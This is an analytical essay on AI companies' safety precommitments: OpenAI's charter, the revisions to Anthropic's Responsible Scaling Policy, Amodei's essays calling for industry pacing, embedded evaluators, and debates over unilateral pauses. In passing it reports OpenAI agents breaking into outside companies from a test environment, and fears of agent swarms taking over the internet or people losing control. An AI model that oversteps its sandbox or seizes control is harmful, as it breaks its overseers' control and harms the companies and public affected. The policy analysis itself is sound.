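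If OpenAI kept its charter's promise to drop out, the leader would face pressure from one less rival. But in Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard drops out only when the leader gives it technology in return, and OpenAI would get nothing under the charter for dropping out. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the condition holds, and eight years after publishing the charter it is still competing. Anthropic could argue that it qualifies, since it stresses safety and said last month that it might be about to cross its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. OpenAI could answer that it is just as close itself, and no outsider could settle the matter.

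### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was much more detailed. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates this commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe it as a commitment to pause. The policy matched each level of capability with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly blank.

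The company has since revised the policy eight times. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives most of the reasons:

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Replaced fixed tests with a broader argument that a model is well below a threshold, and allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three | Fixed tests can miss new risks, and the shorter interval led to rushed work |
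| 2.1 (March 2025) | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level one level ahead | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | No longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders | Too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Dropped the commitment to pause whatever rivals do | If careful companies stop, careless ones set the pace |
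| 3.1 (April 2026) | Stated that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None given |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | To match the threat more closely |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Narrowed the definition of accelerated AI research, and let Anthropic show the full risk reports to as few as 200 employees | To capture only runaway acceleration, and to protect sensitive information |

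Some of these changes look like ordinary repairs. Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late in the policy's first year, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The timing of version 2.2 is more awkward, because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it first had to apply that standard.

Version 3.0 made the most important change. In announcing it, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with two successes: the need to comply had pushed its staff to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. But the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, yet the tests did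 not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

Anthropic also blamed slow governments and the difficulty of meeting the higher safety levels. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". It could have defined those levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would have defeated the purpose. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

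Whether Anthropic broke a promise by rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy depends on whether its original commitments were unconditional. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepts that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that if the promise was conditional, Anthropic could have said so directly. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

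Anthropic's policy seems to have had some value, because the company did build and apply the ASL-3 safeguards. But it did so at what it calls a reasonable cost, and it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels that might have forced it to stop, so its commitment to pause was never tested. The commitment failed as a precommitment because Anthropic could cancel it.

### What the current policy still requires

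Anthropic replaced the old commitment with conditional pledges that apply once it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every rival with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. But if the race is close and even one rival is careless, the policy requires no delay. This is probably the most dangerous situation and the most likely, since Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

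Rivals cannot easily rely on these pledges, because Anthropic alone decides whether its evidence about those rivals is strong enough, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell.

The policy is also easy to change. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, but does not need its consent. The company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so rivals may get no warning. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

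The trigger may already have been met. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), Anthropic announced on the eve of its November stock market debut that it had activated part of the policy. Under the current rules, a highly capable model triggers outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, but not an automatic pause.

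### Amodei's two essays

In September, seven months after Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into outside companies in July. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two of research with today's models could greatly reduce the risk. In his view, slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the problem from them.

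His plan has three parts. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help because some of this coordination might be illegal. Governments would then seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states. The easiest agreement would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

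*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and rules that tie new capabilities to progress on safety. The testers could block a company from training or releasing a model. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait.

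Anthropic is already trying a shorter version, in which it waits 14 days. Amodei also announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

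He still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are too great to give up, and companies can build it safely. In brackets he adds that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Taken literally, this goes further than anything in the current scaling policy, because it does not depend on what rivals do. But it applies only if the company changes its mind, which nobody outside can observe. It also fits poorly with the reasoning behind version 3.0, that a careful company which stops alone may make the world less safe.

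### Agreement from rivals, and suspicion

Altman agreed within hours that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Neither man's statement set a limit that anyone could hold him to.

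Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He was right about the law. Antitrust rules can stop rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, but they do not stop a company from slowing down on its own. ABC News points out that the leading laboratories could slow down at any time. They need government help with the part of the plan that would protect them from falling behind rivals.

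Some critics think the essays are mostly about market position. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI, by contrast, said it would not go public this year while it continued its safety efforts.

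Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. He adds that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the warnings are fake, but it does not answer Karpf, because leaders who believe their own warnings can still prefer rules that suit their companies.

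Amodei thinks competition can improve safety. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. The similar frameworks that followed the first scaling policy support his view. But Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence by racing there itself, and that even its best safety practices are inadequate.

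### What the companies did from August to December

Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't slow the race much, because the company can still train the model, use it for research and start on the next one. A system can also cause harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July from inside a test environment.

| Date (2026) | Action | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
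| August | OpenAI says it will slow development of its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns | Development |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | No restraint |
| Mid-November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | No restraint |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a pause in general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve | Release |
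| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has moved its next pretraining run from November to January or later | Training |
| 30 November | Anthropic adopts the 14-day wait | Use in research |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. No one forced OpenAI to give up a finished product, so this is evidence that a company will sometimes accept a loss for safety. But it was selling a successor about seven weeks later, so it had presumably kept working on its models. Anthropic released new models eight weeks after Amodei's first essay and announced its pause in releases three weeks after that.

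Of the steps on this list, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay comes closest to a slowdown that outsiders could measure. The delay matters in a race with leads of only a few months, as Amodei says, but he hoped to gain a year or two, and gaining even one year would take nearly nine such delays.

The 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because research continues with older models. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, researchers using the old model for 14 days complete work that would have taken 9.3 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 4.7 days. A 90-day wait would delay them by 30. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude remain before people lose control, and calculates that the waits would delay that point by 84 days. If research continued at the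 slower speed during the waits, the delay would be about 28 days. The wait also gives Anthropic's safety and security teams two weeks to work with the new model.

The embedded evaluators may matter more. Amodei reports that they have started work at Anthropic. They could give outsiders a way to check the other promises, which none of the earlier pledges did. METR, one of the organisations he had in mind, has shown it will criticise the company. In October it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Its best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough.

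Karpf doubts that this independence will last. Bank supervisors have power because the law places them inside banks, whereas Anthropic can withdraw its invitation. Evaluators who earn far less than the staff around them may also end up applying for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop. A law requiring access would solve the first problem, and funding from outside the companies would help with the second.

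Both companies have also made large spending commitments. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments in a securities filing in early November, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for this year alone at about $50 billion. Suppliers can enforce their contracts in court, but nobody can sue Anthropic for shortening its 14-day wait. The contracts do not oblige the companies to train stronger models, since they could use the chips to serve customers with existing ones. But a company with bills that large will find a long halt much harder to afford.

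Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but shareholders did not seem to expect the modest measures proposed to cost much.

### Whether one company should stop anyway

In the autumn, a debate began over whether people at the leading companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. Scott Alexander opposed making this the main strategy. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as preferring a pause that includes governments, followed by a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. If both fail, he wants the more careful companies to be free to build a lead and use it to make their systems safe.

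Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this fallback is equivalent to an openly domineering plan to win, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side speed up to stay ahead of the bad one. Tan's saviour premium predicts this behaviour, and two companies that each believe they are the careful one will race each other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to keep building something that might kill everyone.

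Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a more limited pause in which one company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes if the others don't follow. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is simpler than negotiating a definition with rivals. Irving also disputes that a conditional agreement would be easier to get, arguing that companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another, which they seldom do.

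A trial of this sort can be worth the risk, as it is for the shopkeepers who are friends. Both now open on Sundays and get 1 each. If one closes for a single Sunday, she loses 1. If her friend then joins her for the next ten Sundays, she gains 5 each time, or 50 in total, so the trial is worthwhile if there is more than a 2% chance that her friend will follow. It would not work between the rivals, because each would rather stay open and take the extra customers, unless she expected the other to reopen in response. It is also a bad idea if closing for one Sunday could put the shopkeeper out of business. A company with a lead of several months can therefore try a short pause more safely than one that is level with its rivals.

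In March, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, had made a broader case for restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He starts from the fact that making each new generation of AI safe takes time, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. In his view, anyone who admits that humanity might need to slow down to survive, but refuses to prepare for it, is planning to die if that need arises. He wants to "build the brakes" now, even if nobody uses them yet.

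He takes the objections seriously. Governments can limit computing more easily than ideas, so any chips outside their control become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Deciding when to resume is harder than stopping, because countries might have to show one another their secret methods to agree that a new system is safe. International restraint could also concentrate power, give an advantage to authoritarian governments, provoke a backlash, or let progress build up and then arrive all at once.

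These objections apply more to a badly designed halt than to preparing for one. Inspection methods and chip records would be useful even if governments never agreed to stop, although the people who controlled them would gain power. A company that pauses alone can resume without anyone's permission, which avoids the problem of resuming but also means its rivals cannot rely on the pause. Carlsmith's worry about losing ground to authoritarian states applies to a long pause by American companies alone, but much less to a six-week delay.

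### How far the lesson carries over to states

Anthropic's scaling policy suggests that a promise is weak when the company that made it can rewrite it and rivals have not made the same promise. States have this problem too, and it may be worse for them because no higher authority can punish them. A researcher can resign publicly from Anthropic, as one did in September, at much less risk than someone in a secret military project would face.

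States are better placed than companies in other ways. They can legally agree to limit production, whereas companies that do so may break antitrust law. They can also demand inspections, use spies and satellites to check what inspectors are told, and withhold chips from a state that cheats. So the companies' failure to agree on a joint pause is only weak evidence that governments would fail. The companies' willingness to delay a model for a few weeks is equally weak evidence that governments would accept a halt lasting years, especially if generals thought the next model would decide a war.

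The sample is also tiny, consisting mainly of two American companies that hire from the same pool of researchers, and most of the relevant events happened within four months. Neither company has tried a deposit, a lock or a penalty that someone else controls, so their record is mostly evidence about promises backed by reputation, not about stronger devices.
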